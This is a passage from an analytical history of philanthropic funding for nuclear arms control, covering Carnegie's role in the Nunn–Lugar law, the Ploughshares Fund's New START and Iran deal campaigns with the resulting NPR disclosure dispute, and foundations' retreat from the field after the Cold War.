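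This is a weak comparison, though, because other things changed besides the briefing. Nunn gained a Republican partner. The amendment was also much narrower, as Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, noted when explaining why he was co-sponsoring it. The sponsors had removed the humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers and arms workers. They let the president decide whether to spend any money, and before he did, he had to certify that each recipient was committed to six things, including complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Senator Joseph Biden thought such conditions illogical when the purpose was to destroy weapons aimed at the United States, but they made it easier for sceptics to vote yes.

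| Provision | Nunn–Aspin (withdrawn 13 November 1991) | Nunn–Lugar (passed the Senate 25 November 1991) | Added for fiscal 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, storing and destroying weapons | Yes | Yes | Already in law |
| Humanitarian aid | Yes | No; a separate amendment covered airlifts | No |
| Converting arms factories | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cleaning up military sites | Yes | No | Yes |
| Housing for discharged missile officers | Yes | No | Yes |

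The sponsors of Nunn–Aspin withdrew it before the Senate could vote on it, and the U.S. Senate's list of recorded votes doesn't include one on it. Soskis's statement that several senators voted against it and later switched sides is therefore doubtful too. Some senators surely changed their minds, as Nunn and Lugar say, but nobody knows how many would have opposed Nunn–Aspin.

### What Carnegie and its grantees contributed

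The grants helped in three ways, though the evidence is better for some than for others. Grantees wrote an analysis, Hamburg brought them together with the senators, and years of earlier grants had supported the experts and helped them get to know one another.

Soskis left open how much of the research reached the law. The Congressional Record provides part of the answer. Congress's formal finding that the breakup posed "three types of danger to nuclear safety and stability" repeats Nunn's summary of the Harvard study almost word for word, including the phrase "emerging political structures", probably because Carter had helped the aides with the draft. But the law's remedy, paying to move, store and destroy weapons, was already in Nunn–Aspin. The Harvard team thus gave Congress a clear account of the danger and evidence for a policy that Nunn already favoured.

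Nunn also influenced the researchers. One of Carter's former Harvard colleagues, later a senior official on the National Security Council staff, said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch any particular programme. Nunn was looking for tools and found several appealing ideas in the project, and his interest made the researchers work faster and with more focus.

The evidence that Hamburg acted as a go-between comes from people who were there. One participant called him the "principal instigator" of the meeting, and another stressed how much the senators trusted him. Nunn and Lugar already knew Carter and Perry from earlier Carnegie meetings, so they did not depend on Hamburg for an introduction. Within days of Nunn–Aspin's withdrawal, he saw that the senators needed the study and that the researchers needed the senators' support, and he brought them together. A foundation president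 with good contacts could do that while spending almost nothing. It is also the contribution that someone else could most easily have made, since any of the senators' aides could have telephoned Harvard.

The long-term grants are the hardest to connect to the vote, but their effect is easier to see afterwards. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg. When they returned, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to add money for converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing discharged officers. These were most of the items the sponsors had cut to get the first law passed.

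Then the researchers went into government. Perry became secretary of defence in 1994. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme, and Laura Holgate, his assistant at Harvard, later directed it as a deputy assistant secretary. According to the U.S. Department of War, Carter, by then secretary of defence, gave the first Nunn–Lugar Trailblazer awards in 2016 to Holgate, to two officials who had run or coordinated the work, and to Jane Wales, who had managed the grants at Carnegie. Carnegie could not have arranged these appointments, but it had paid for several of the appointees to work on the problem for years before anyone in government was responsible for solving it.

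Scott Kohler's case study gives MacArthur more credit than most accounts do. Kohler warned that drawing "a straight line" from the grants to the law would be a gross oversimplification, but he thought Carnegie and MacArthur had helped shape the research agenda.

### The experts as an epistemic community

*Politics & The Bomb*, Sara Kutchesfahani's 2010 dissertation at University College London, makes the most developed argument for the experts' influence. It uses the idea of an epistemic community, which political scientists took up in the early 1990s. An epistemic community is a network of specialists who share an understanding of how a problem works, some values, and a view of what governments should do about it. Officials turn to people who seem to know when events make them unsure of what is happening or what they want. The specialists then influence policy by defining the problem, though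 they have no votes or budget.

In her account, a community of American and Soviet experts formed in about five months after the August coup. Aspin's proposal started the discussion, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford contributed a body of work, and four Soviet specialists came to Washington to ask for help. Drafting the law brought everyone together. Through repeated meetings, the experts spread the view that the weapons threatened American and international security. Hamburg introduced them to senators who could turn their proposals into law. Several of the experts then took jobs running the programme, which kept their ideas in use after the crisis.

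Experts' ideas explain the content of the law well, but they explain the vote less well. Congress had never paid to dismantle a rival's arsenal, and the Pentagon was unlikely to have had a detailed plan ready for Nunn and Lugar. But most senators already seemed to accept that loose nuclear weapons were dangerous. They were unsure how voters would react to sending money to Moscow during a recession. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, said Bush had been unfairly criticised for helping people overseas and hoped the vote would end the criticism. Byrd explained his position to his constituents in West Virginia. These senators wanted political cover, which a large bipartisan majority could provide better than any study.

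Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the experts, who had reason to remember their own ideas as decisive. One told Kutchesfahani that the "Nunn–Lugar idea came from academics". The claim is fair for the Harvard study's recommendation but leaves out the proposal Nunn and Aspin had already made.

### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Much of what led to the law did not depend on foundations. Carter and Perry themselves wrote that Nunn and Lugar had begun to worry about loose weapons long before the Soviet Union fell apart. Bush had already proposed cooperation on storing and destroying nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had asked for help. People well outside Carnegie's circle were also thinking about the question. In September 1991, Spring examined it for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, although he complained that Western leaders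 were using fear about the weapons to justify propping up the central government in Moscow.

Soviet visitors gave the most direct warnings. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons, and asked for help. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, and two analysts from the USA–Canada institute, Sergei Rogov and Andrei Kokoshin, visited between late October and mid-November. An American arms control expert told Kutchesfahani that "none of this would have happened without Russian involvement", and Lugar later credited Russian leaders with the warnings that led to the law.

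Kutchesfahani also credits the visitors with turning the argument from charity to national security. Soskis was not convinced, because American researchers had also been making the security argument. The timing is another reason to doubt that the warnings were enough by themselves. Kutchesfahani estimates that Mikhailov spoke to the senators around 24 October, which would mean they heard his plea almost three weeks before Nunn–Aspin collapsed.

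Some of the visitors also had ties to the foundations. Rogov and Kokoshin worked at the Soviet partner institute in the Carnegie-supported consortium, and Kokoshin had taken part in joint committees with American scholars since the 1978 Pugwash meeting. Their warnings therefore can't be treated as wholly independent of the grants. Mikhailov came as a government official with a budget problem, so his warnings can be counted as something that would have happened without them.

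Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, "but almost undoubtedly not as fast". This is reasonable because Nunn had the idea, the staff and the chairmanship, but Congress was days from adjourning. During the debate, Nunn told Byrd that he did not know whether they could do in February or March what they might do in the next few weeks.

Soskis's case is weaker when he argues that a delay of months might have been the difference between secure and unsecured weapons. The most portable weapons were the tactical ones, and the Russian military had finished moving those out of the other republics by the spring of 1992, before much American aid could arrive. Passing the law in November 1991 gave Soviet and then Russian officials a reason to expect help and got American experts to Moscow and Kyiv by March, but it did not put equipment at storage sites that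 winter. If Congress had waited until spring, the likelier result would have been a slower start to the expensive work of the mid-1990s, or no law at all if the 1992 presidential campaign had made aid to Russia politically impossible.

### What the programme achieved

The Pentagon ran the effort as the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. Lugar kept a running tally of what had been dismantled or eliminated. By December 2009 it included 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile sites, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 metric tons of chemical weapons.

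Gloria Duffy, who helped run the programme in the 1990s, gave later totals in a 2016 column for the Commonwealth Club, the California public forum she headed. She counted 2,650 missiles and bombers that could have carried warheads to the United States, more than 11,000 warheads, and two million artillery rounds holding 5,400 metric tons of lethal chemicals. She put the cost at more than $15 billion. Her warhead figure includes those the programme only helped to eliminate, so the difference between her figure and Lugar's does not measure seven years of progress. Some of the dismantling would have happened without American money, because Moscow had promised to destroy thousands of weapons before Congress acted. One Soviet official said the job would take forty years with the country's existing capacity, so the programme's main effect on those warheads was probably to speed up their dismantling.

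Duffy credits a Harvard–Stanford team, funded mainly by Carnegie, with conceiving the Nunn–Lugar approach in 1990–91. She is knowledgeable, but she was also praising colleagues on the programme's twenty-fifth anniversary. Few would dispute that the destroyed missiles and empty silos are real achievements. Most participants also believe the programme prevented a theft or sale that would have ended in a nuclear explosion, but nobody can test this.

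### The critics

The first years went slowly. The 1991 law let the Pentagon spend from its existing accounts but provided no new money, and officials had to notify Congress fifteen days before committing funds. American agencies disagreed over procedures, and negotiators needed time to agree on where Americans could go and what they could see. In the 1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the programme as an emergency response that had become "a Pentagon bureaucracy". It argued that the programme had done relatively little, and that projects such as converting arms factories and housing former officers did little or nothing to curb the spread of nuclear weapons.

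The senators had revived those provisions after the trip that Carnegie helped pay for, so Cato's complaint applies partly to Carnegie's role. The programme did later destroy enough weapons to rebut the charge that little had been destroyed. Defenders of the housing money argued that Russia could not easily disband missile units if their officers had nowhere to live.

Efforts to find civilian work for weapons scientists have a worse record. Duffy lists the move of many scientists into civilian jobs among the successes. But in *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011), the political scientist Sharon Weiner found that American programmes meant to keep weapons expertise from spreading had largely failed to move scientists into lasting civilian work. She put much of the blame on the American agencies, which shaped the projects around their own interests. In 2007, congressional auditors examined 97 Energy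 Department projects and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. These programmes were separate from the Pentagon's work on missiles and warheads, but they addressed a danger that the Harvard study had named in 1991.

Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 prompted a different objection, that Ukraine would have been safer if it had kept its weapons. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Kyiv to give them up, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the decision, thinks Ukraine did the right thing. It lacked the money to maintain nearly 1,700 ageing warheads, and most of its politicians wanted them gone. Clinton's diplomacy influenced the outcome more than the dismantling fund did, though American money made the agreement easier for Kyiv to accept.

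Cooperation with Russia had shrunk before the fighting in Ukraine began in 2014. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement under which Americans had worked at its weapons sites, and the agreement lapsed the following year. Some nuclear security projects continued under a narrower arrangement until December 2014, when Russian officials told their American counterparts that most of that work would stop too. The Pentagon still runs the programme in other countries, and much of the money now goes to detecting dangerous diseases and securing the laboratories that handle them.

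## Ploughshares, the Iran nuclear deal and the "echo chamber" dispute

Unlike the Carnegie Corporation, which left the campaigning to Nunn and Lugar in 1991, the Ploughshares Fund runs campaigns itself. It ran one for New START in 2010 and a longer one for the Iran nuclear deal. In 2016 the Iran campaign set off a public dispute over whether Ploughshares had paid people to repeat the White House's arguments.

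A research grant pays someone to answer a question, even if the funder may not like the answer, while an advocacy grant pays people to persuade others of an answer already chosen. In 2013 Ploughshares gave the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, $80,000 for a task force "working to inform the debate" on Iran. Two years later it gave the Brookings Institution $75,000 so that Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, could "analyze, explain and endorse" a settlement. Both descriptions come from Ploughshares' annual reports, which the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, searched for its paper *The White House's Iran Treaty Echo Chamber*. Ploughshares specified the conclusion of the Brookings work in advance, although an expert can also endorse a deal because his analysis supports it.

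### The New START campaign

New START needed Republican votes because a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Ploughshares began its work on the treaty in January 2010, three months before Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it, by gathering about fifty experts and campaigners to agree on a plan.

In its *2010 Annual Report* (2010), Ploughshares Fund explained how the groups divided the work. Technical experts from the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Federation of American Scientists advised officials drafting the administration's nuclear policy. Analysts at Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment wrote papers and gave private briefings. Ploughshares' own lobbyist, Robert Leonard, coordinated campaigners' visits to dozens of Senate offices. Media specialists held "war room" calls to agree on talking points, then supplied newspapers with opinion pieces by retired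 officers. Campaigners call these officers "validators" because sceptical senators are more likely to believe them than a peace group.

Local groups focused on two Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee, Johnny Isakson of Georgia and Bob Corker of Tennessee. Isakson's office received more than 800 calls and 1,700 letters, and the campaign helped place twelve opinion pieces in Georgia. At a town hall meeting Isakson said, "I had no idea that this many people in Georgia cared about nuclear weapons." In Tennessee 75 ministers wrote privately to Corker, and a coalition made 1,300 calls to his office. Both men voted for the treaty in committee and again on 22 December 2010, when the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, and the treaty received six more votes than it needed.

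In *Senate Approves New START Treaty*, Ploughshares claimed a "key role" in the treaty's approval. In *Grantees' Work Helps Push New START Over the Finish Line*, the Carnegie Corporation also credited its current and past grantees with important roles. Leonard's *Lessons Learned from the New Start Campaign* put the support of serving and retired military leaders first, ahead of pressure from constituents.

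To win over Republicans, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, but none of these accounts gives that promise much weight. One of the factories, the Y-12 plant, is in Corker's home state of Tennessee, so he had his own reason to vote yes, though the calls and letters may have made it easier. Ploughshares then spent years campaigning against the administration's nuclear spending plans.

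### Building a coalition on Iran

Iran had hidden an enrichment plant until 2002, and Western governments suspected it wanted the ability to build a bomb. Ploughshares wanted a negotiated limit on the programme and feared an American or Israeli attack. In 2010–11 it paid the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, $125,000 for work that included promoting a peaceful solution, and gave $50,000 to the Iran Project, a group of former diplomats who favoured talks. The Iran grants that the Capital Research Center itemised total about $700,000 for 2010–11 and nearly $1.9 million for 2015.

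Ploughshares put its five-year total for Iran grants at over $11 million in a 2015 essay by its president, Joseph Cirincione, and at almost $12 million in its annual report. The grants itemised by the Capital Research Center for the whole period add up to less than half of that, but the Center listed only highlights, and Ploughshares may have counted money for groups that worked only partly on Iran. Carl Robichaud estimated that Ploughshares gave $4–5 million a year to all nuclear work, so Ploughshares' own total would mean that about half of its grants went to work on Iran.

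Much of this money came from other foundations. Cortellessa reported in *Where Did Ploughshares Get Funds To Sell Iran Deal?* that the MacArthur, Hewlett and Open Society foundations and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund each gave Ploughshares more than $100,000 in 2015. Love's *Ploughshares Fund*, a page on the Prospect Hill Foundation's site, recorded a smaller challenge grant of $25,000 "for the Iran Campaign", which Ploughshares had to match with other donations. Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, said in *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal* that the work "hasn't really been a high-cost enterprise".

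The Jewish news agency JTA reported that a loose coalition had coordinated strategy since late 2013 and occasionally consulted the White House. By summer 2015 its members were meeting weekly in Ploughshares' Washington office to plan advertising, letters and petitions. Cirincione counted more than 85 organisations and 200 individuals in the network. Ploughshares paid for some of their work, including "boot camps" on Iran's nuclear programme for congressional staff, a comedy video and a channel between American Catholic bishops and Iranian clerics. Grantees, partners and allies published more than 800 opinion pieces at important moments in the campaign.

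Ploughshares's own accounts differ on how tightly it controlled the coalition. In 2010 its leaders called themselves "proactive, involved and directive". After the Iran vote, Cirincione wrote that "none were told what to do", yet in the annual report version of the same essay he wrote that the partners had "honed messages" together. Replying to critics in 2016, Ploughshares said it had led the coalition's strategy group but had funded only about one-eighth of the members over five years.

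### The Senate votes of September 2015

Obama treated the Iran deal as a political commitment between governments, not a treaty, so he didn't need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In May 2015 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Corker, that gave it time to review any agreement. Congress could reject the deal by passing a resolution of disapproval, but Obama would veto it, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Supporters could therefore save the deal with 34 senators, or keep the resolution from reaching a final vote with 41.

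The negotiators finished on 14 July. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship out 98 percent of its enriched uranium, under close inspection. In return the other governments would lift sanctions.

| Date in September 2015 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Senate, to end debate on the resolution of disapproval | 58–42, two short of the 60 needed |
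| 11 | House, to approve the deal | 162–269, approval failed |
| 15 | Senate, second attempt to end debate | 56–42 |
| 17 | Senate, third attempt to end debate | 56–42 |

Every Republican senator opposed the deal, including Corker and Isakson. Four Democrats joined them: Ben Cardin, Joe Manchin, Robert Menendez and Charles Schumer. The resolution against the deal never reached Obama's desk, although Cortellessa wrote that it failed because its backers could not override a veto.

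### The 2015 grants

The Associated Press later listed the largest sums from Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2015* (2015), and MPR News' *Did $100K grant to NPR help sell Iran nukes deal?* reproduced the list. Some of these totals include money for work unrelated to Iran. The Arms Control Association received $282,500, for example, but the only grant the Capital Research Center could tie to the negotiations was for $10,000. The table gives each recipient's grants for Iran work and, where it differs, its total for the year.

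| Recipient | 2015 grants for Iran work | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| J Street, a liberal Jewish lobby group, and its education fund | $576,500 | Campaigning, research, mobilising Jewish support |
| National Iranian American Council | $245,000 (total over $281,000) | Advocacy and media work |
| ReThink Media | $130,000, partly for US weapons issues | Media training and outreach |
| Center for a New American Security | $125,000 | Research on the negotiations |
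| National Public Radio (NPR) | $100,000, partly for other nuclear subjects | National security reporting |
| New Security Action Network | $95,000 | Comedy video by Funny or Die |
| Atlantic Council | $80,000 (total $182,500) | Iran Task Force |
| Brookings Institution | $75,000 (total $225,000) | Robert Einhorn's analysis and endorsement |
| Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby | $75,000 | Educating Congress, including a lobby day |
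| Princeton University | $70,000 | Work of Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian ambassador |
| US Conference of Catholic Bishops | $50,000 | Contacts with Iranian religious leaders |
| Arms Control Association | $10,000 (total $282,500) | Analysis from the site of the talks |

Nearly a third of the money in the Center's 2015 list went to J Street. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported grants of $150,000 to J Street and $425,500 to its education fund, $1,000 less in total than the Associated Press reported. The grants were likely this large because AIPAC, the largest pro-Israel lobby, was urging undecided Democrats to vote against the deal, and several of them had many Jewish constituents or donors.

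Cirincione claimed that opponents had outspent supporters "by at least 10-1, including a $40 million ad campaign", but he gave no total for either side. In the summer of 2015, press reports put the planned budget of Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran, a group AIPAC had set up to run advertisements, at $20 million to $40 million. By mid-August, reporters had traced about $11 million of the group's spending on network television.

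On the supporters' side, Ploughshares' 2015 Iran grants, including NPR's, total about $2 million. J Street also announced about $2 million in advertising, some of which Ploughshares may have paid for. Comparing $40 million with $4 million gives Cirincione's ten-to-one ratio, but using the lower figure for the opponents' budget gives five to one. Even $40 million is less than four times the $11 million that Ploughshares claimed over five years. These comparisons also leave out government staff who worked for the deal. Opponents almost certainly spent several times as much on advertising as supporters did, but the ten-to-one ratio depends on the highest estimate of the opponents' spending and a narrow count of the supporters'. A 2016 version of the essay dropped the ratio and said only that the other side "had more money".

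### The Rhodes profile

On 5 May 2016 the *New York Times Magazine* published David Samuels's profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser for communications. Samuels wrote that "legions of arms-control experts" had appeared at think tanks and on social media in the spring of 2015 and become sources for poorly informed reporters. When he asked about them, Rhodes replied, "We created an echo chamber," and added, "They were saying things that validated what we had given them to say."

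Elsewhere in the profile, Rhodes said the White House had used "test drives" to find out who could carry its message and how to use outside groups, naming Ploughshares and the Iran Project. Many later accounts combined the two passages. In *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber*, Smith wrote that Rhodes had included Ploughshares among the people who validated what the White House gave them, but in the published quotations Rhodes said that about unnamed experts. He did say the White House had used Ploughshares, which is awkward for a charity that presented its partners as independent.

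Samuels's phrase "freshly minted experts" doesn't fit the people Ploughshares paid. Einhorn had worked on the government's Iran policy, and the Arms Control Association had existed since 1971. Quartz's *Can Ben Rhodes, a 38-year-old White House speechwriter, possibly be the second-most* criticised the profile for factual errors and for attacking journalists without giving them a chance to respond. On 8 May Rhodes replied that the White House had openly given information about the deal to anyone interested, including outside organisations and journalists.

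Republicans on the House Oversight Committee called a hearing for 17 May, titled "White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal". They asked Rhodes to testify, but the administration refused, citing executive privilege, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported. Michael Doran, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, appeared. In *White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Doran argued that Obama had hidden a larger plan to befriend Iran and withdraw from the Middle East. He said Rhodes's staff had supplied reporters with stories, which a network of think tanks and campaign groups then confirmed. One of those stories was that talks became possible after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, supposedly a moderate, in June 2013, but American officials had begun secret talks in Oman in 2012.

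Doran never mentioned Ploughshares in his prepared testimony. He blamed the president and proposed shrinking the National Security Council staff as a remedy.

Suzanne Maloney, an Iran specialist at Brookings, had already answered the charge in *Deception and the Iran deal*, writing that Samuels never substantiated it. Participants said the secret talks had achieved little before Rouhani's election, and journalists had reported them long before the final agreement. The day after the agreement, Obama said that it did not depend on Iran becoming a liberal democracy. Maloney acknowledged that Rhodes had run an aggressive campaign, but wrote that opponents had matched or exceeded it.

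Maloney is more convincing about the secret talks. News of them broke in November 2013, almost two years before the Senate voted, so any senator could have taken them into account. Doran has a stronger case about what Obama emphasized. Obama publicly connected the opening for diplomacy with Rouhani's election, and a listener who knew nothing else would have thought that the talks began in 2013. Maloney's employer, Brookings, had received Ploughshares money, so it had a stake in the campaign she was defending.

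### Was the funding disclosed?

On 20 May the Associated Press reported that Ploughshares had given NPR $100,000 in 2015, and about $700,000 since 2005, for national security reporting. Every grant description since 2010 mentioned Iran. Ploughshares had also paid for reporting at other outlets, including the nonprofit institute associated with *The Nation*.

Ploughshares had disclosed the grants in its annual reports, where reporters found them. Cirincione discussed the negotiations on NPR at least twice in 2015, but the network told listeners only once that Ploughshares was one of its funders. In a March 2015 story about a nuclear conference, NPR interviewed him and two other supporters of the deal whose organisations had either taken Ploughshares money or joined the coalition. It did not mention any of these connections.

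A week after the story, NPR's ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen, described these failures in *Did Ploughshares Grant Skew NPR's Iran Deal Coverage?* She found that NPR had left two Ploughshares grants, from 2006 and 2010, out of its annual reports. The 2015 report listed Ploughshares only as a supporter, with no indication that it was funding journalism on a particular subject.

Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran, the largest advertiser against the deal, had a tax status that let it keep its donors' names private. Critics could examine Ploughshares' grants because it had published them, but nobody could do the same with the opposition group's funding.

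### Did the grants change what people said?

Smith, then at Hudson, argued that Ploughshares must have wanted to shape coverage, because otherwise it would have been wasting its donors' money. He pointed to a "Cultural Strategy Report" that Ploughshares commissioned in 2014, in which consultants noted that earlier grants for reporters at *The Nation* and *Mother Jones* "did not generate the desired volume of coverage".

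This is good evidence that Ploughshares wanted more coverage of nuclear weapons, and Ploughshares said so when it defended paying for coverage of under-reported subjects. It is weaker evidence that Ploughshares wanted to dictate what reporters wrote, which both it and NPR denied. In *NPR pushes back against allegation it was influenced in Iran treaty coverage* (2016), Michael Oreskes, NPR's head of news, told MPR News that the firewall between funders and the newsroom was "absolute".

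Jensen's office checked 254 NPR stories about the deal from January 2015 onwards and classed 118 as neutral. The other 136 included 160 people speaking for the deal and 102 speaking against it. NPR interviewed Obama and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, twice each, and gave plenty of time to critics in Congress. Jensen concluded that the firewall had held, though the number of favourable voices surprised her.

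NPR may have aired more supporters than opponents because Ploughshares funded it, because the coalition was good at offering guests, or because most of the nuclear specialists whom reporters would normally call supported the deal. The count can't distinguish between these explanations without a comparison to a broadcaster that took no Ploughshares money, which Jensen did not make.

Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman from Kansas, complained that NPR had refused to interview him. The network first said it had no record of his requests, then admitted that it had booked him in August 2015 and cancelled, as the Associated Press reported in *NPR ombudsman has issues with funding by pro-Iran deal group*. Days after cancelling, it interviewed Schumer, who had just announced that he would oppose the deal. Jensen thought Schumer's opposition was the more important story, since most Democrats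 supported Obama.

The most specific complaint about the experts came from a group that wanted negotiations. In 2014 the Institute for Science and International Security, run by the physicist David Albright, found that the Arms Control Association and the National Iranian American Council had given an incomplete account of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which is much closer to weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel is. The two groups had reported that Iran would turn more of this uranium into fuel, but had not explained how much of the rest was not in finished fuel assemblies, from which it would be harder to recover. Albright's staff blamed "groupthink". They had left an email list on Iran that Ploughshares sponsored because discussion there "too often devolved into poor analysis".

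Smith treated this as proof that Ploughshares had paid for misleading fact sheets. The institute was more careful, writing that the mistakes might not be deliberate and that it did not know whether the list still existed. Ploughshares also named Albright's institute, a persistent critic, among the groups it had funded. Maloney, whose employer had received a grant, openly disputed the coalition's main argument that the only real alternative to the deal was war.

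In *How the Liberal Echo Chamber Sold the Lie of 'Moderate' Iranian Leaders*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2016) objected most strongly to the Princeton grant. Mousavian had been a spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators and still defended the programme, and Phillips thought the money amounted to "subsidizing Iran's propaganda efforts" in the United States. His former job was public knowledge, and he had lost it under an earlier, more hard-line president. But the grant is hard to see as neutral research, because its purposes included his "policymaker engagement" on the settlement.

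The grants probably changed few recipients' minds. J Street, the Quaker lobby and the National Iranian American Council had favoured diplomacy for years, and Ploughshares chose them for that reason. The money let them speak more often, in more places and with better-prepared arguments. But someone who heard a rabbi, a retired officer and a nuclear analyst all support the deal might wrongly count three separate judgements, not knowing that all three had settled on their arguments through the same network.

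### Did the campaign change votes?

Mary Lloyd Estrin, who chaired Ploughshares' board, wrote that civil society had played an "absolutely critical role" in "tipping the scales". Two more senators voting against the deal would have ended the debate and sent the resolution to Obama, but overriding his veto would have taken nine more senators rather than two and, based on the House vote, about 19 more representatives.

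The campaign plausibly kept two wavering Democrats in line and so spared Obama from having to use his veto. It is much less likely that nine Democratic senators would have turned against their own president on his main foreign policy goal if J Street had received no funding. Even Smith wrote that "Rhodes may be giving Ploughshares too much credit", since presidents usually get their way in foreign affairs. His judgement about the votes is sound, though it fits poorly with his claim that Ploughshares had corrupted the debate.

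Polls cast doubt on Cirincione's further claim that his partners were "decisive in the battle for public opinion". The Pew Research Center found that approval of the deal fell from 33 percent in July 2015 to 21 percent in early September, while the campaign was at its height. Many Americans had no opinion. Supporters did turn out in large numbers at town hall meetings that August, and senators may pay more attention to a full hall than to a national poll. But party loyalty and the administration's own lobbying seem to explain Democratic support in Congress better than a change in public opinion, since most of the public did not back the deal.

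Maloney also argued that opponents never produced a convincing alternative, and that this mattered most in Congress. No senator is on record as having switched position because of a Ploughshares grantee, and none is named in the campaign's own accounts.

### Was it proper?

Ploughshares broke no obvious rule by campaigning. As a public charity it may lobby within limits, and American groups across the political spectrum fund coalitions. While it supported Obama on Iran, it was also fighting his plan to spend about $1 trillion on new nuclear weapons, which undercuts Smith's charge that it worked "on behalf of the state".

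Ploughshares was close to the Obama administration, however. Chuck Hagel, who sat on its board in 2010, became Obama's defence secretary in 2013, and Cirincione had advised Obama's 2008 campaign. People with such ties can hold honest opinions, but readers deserve to know about the ties when those opinions are presented as independent analysis. Critics have since made a similar complaint about the donors behind AI safety work.

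The NPR grant is harder to defend than the grants to groups that openly campaigned, such as J Street. NPR's listeners expected impartial reporting, but the network was taking money to cover a disputed subject from a leading participant in the dispute. Jensen found no corruption but still advised NPR to consider refusing grants with such specific terms. Ploughshares could have avoided the problem by giving NPR unrestricted money, or by giving it nothing in a year when Ploughshares was campaigning on the subject.

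### After the vote

In March 2017, NPR changed its practice so that journalists would receive monthly lists of funders and be responsible for disclosing conflicts (Mullin, 2017). Until then, it had withheld funders' names from reporters to protect their independence and had relied on senior supervisors to catch problems.

Pompeo, by then secretary of state, revived the accusation in January 2020, just after quarrelling with an NPR interviewer. He said that NPR had received undisclosed money from Ploughshares in 2015. Ploughshares replied that the claim was false because its grants were a matter of public record. Its annual reports did list the grants, but the reply did not address NPR's failures to disclose the funding on air. Ploughshares survived the affair and still makes grants, but opponents of arms control could now use the phrase "echo chamber" to describe experts who agree with one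 another and share a funder.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them one after another. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. By May 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, while the deal had allowed it 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent.

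Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites. That September Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore United Nations sanctions, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer bound it. As of 2026, nothing remains of the deal in practice. Cirincione had written in 2015 that the campaign had stopped both an Iranian bomb and an unnecessary war. The deal's limits worked while the United States and Iran kept to them, but the war he had feared came ten years later.

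The rules that made the deal easier to save in 2015 also made it easier to abandon. Obama needed only a minority of senators, so the campaign could concentrate on Democrats, and no Republican senator had a stake in the result when Trump took office. A president can also leave a treaty, as Trump did in 2019 with the one that banned intermediate-range missiles. But New START, which 13 Republicans voted for, outlasted his first term. The United States and Russia extended it in 2021, and it expired after its full fifteen years on 5 February 2026, the date Ploughshares marked in *The New START treaty expired* (2026).

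## Why funders left after the Cold War

By the time Ploughshares campaigned for the Iran deal in 2015, several foundations that had paid for nuclear work in the 1990s had stopped. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations had left the field, the Rockefeller Foundation had cut back, and the Hewlett Foundation had joined and left within seven years. New donors had also arrived, and the largest was Ted Turner, who joined in 2001.

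### Optimism in the 1990s

Geoffrey Wiseman, a former Australian diplomat, took over the Ford Foundation's peace and security grants in 1992, when Ford had the largest endowment of any American foundation. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Geoffrey Wiseman* (2023), he recalled "a general impression that many of the nuclear issues had been resolved". Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia seemed to be becoming a democracy. Wiseman had a few million dollars a year, and his priorities were arms control, United Nations peacekeeping and new ideas about security. His arms control grants tended to focus on conventional weapons.

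He still made nuclear grants, including about $300,000 to a little-known group led by William Potter at the Monterey Institute in California. The group became one of the main training centres for nonproliferation specialists. But in his three years Ford also funded roughly 70 organisations for the first time, many of them working on peacekeeping or conflict in general, and it gave less to some of its older grantees to make room for them.

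Chris Wing, who succeeded him in 1995, had coordinated disarmament work for a Quaker organisation. She recalled in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Chris Wing* (2023) that people told her foundations should now turn to local wars. Apartheid had ended, American and Russian officials were cooperating, and governments had just made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Wing thought they were wrong about the nuclear danger and kept nuclear weapons in her programme, though Ford had not hired her to work on them. She also funded work on American military spending and on regional conflict, including in West Africa. Her grants came to about $50 million over ten years, and she never worked out how much of that went to nuclear work.

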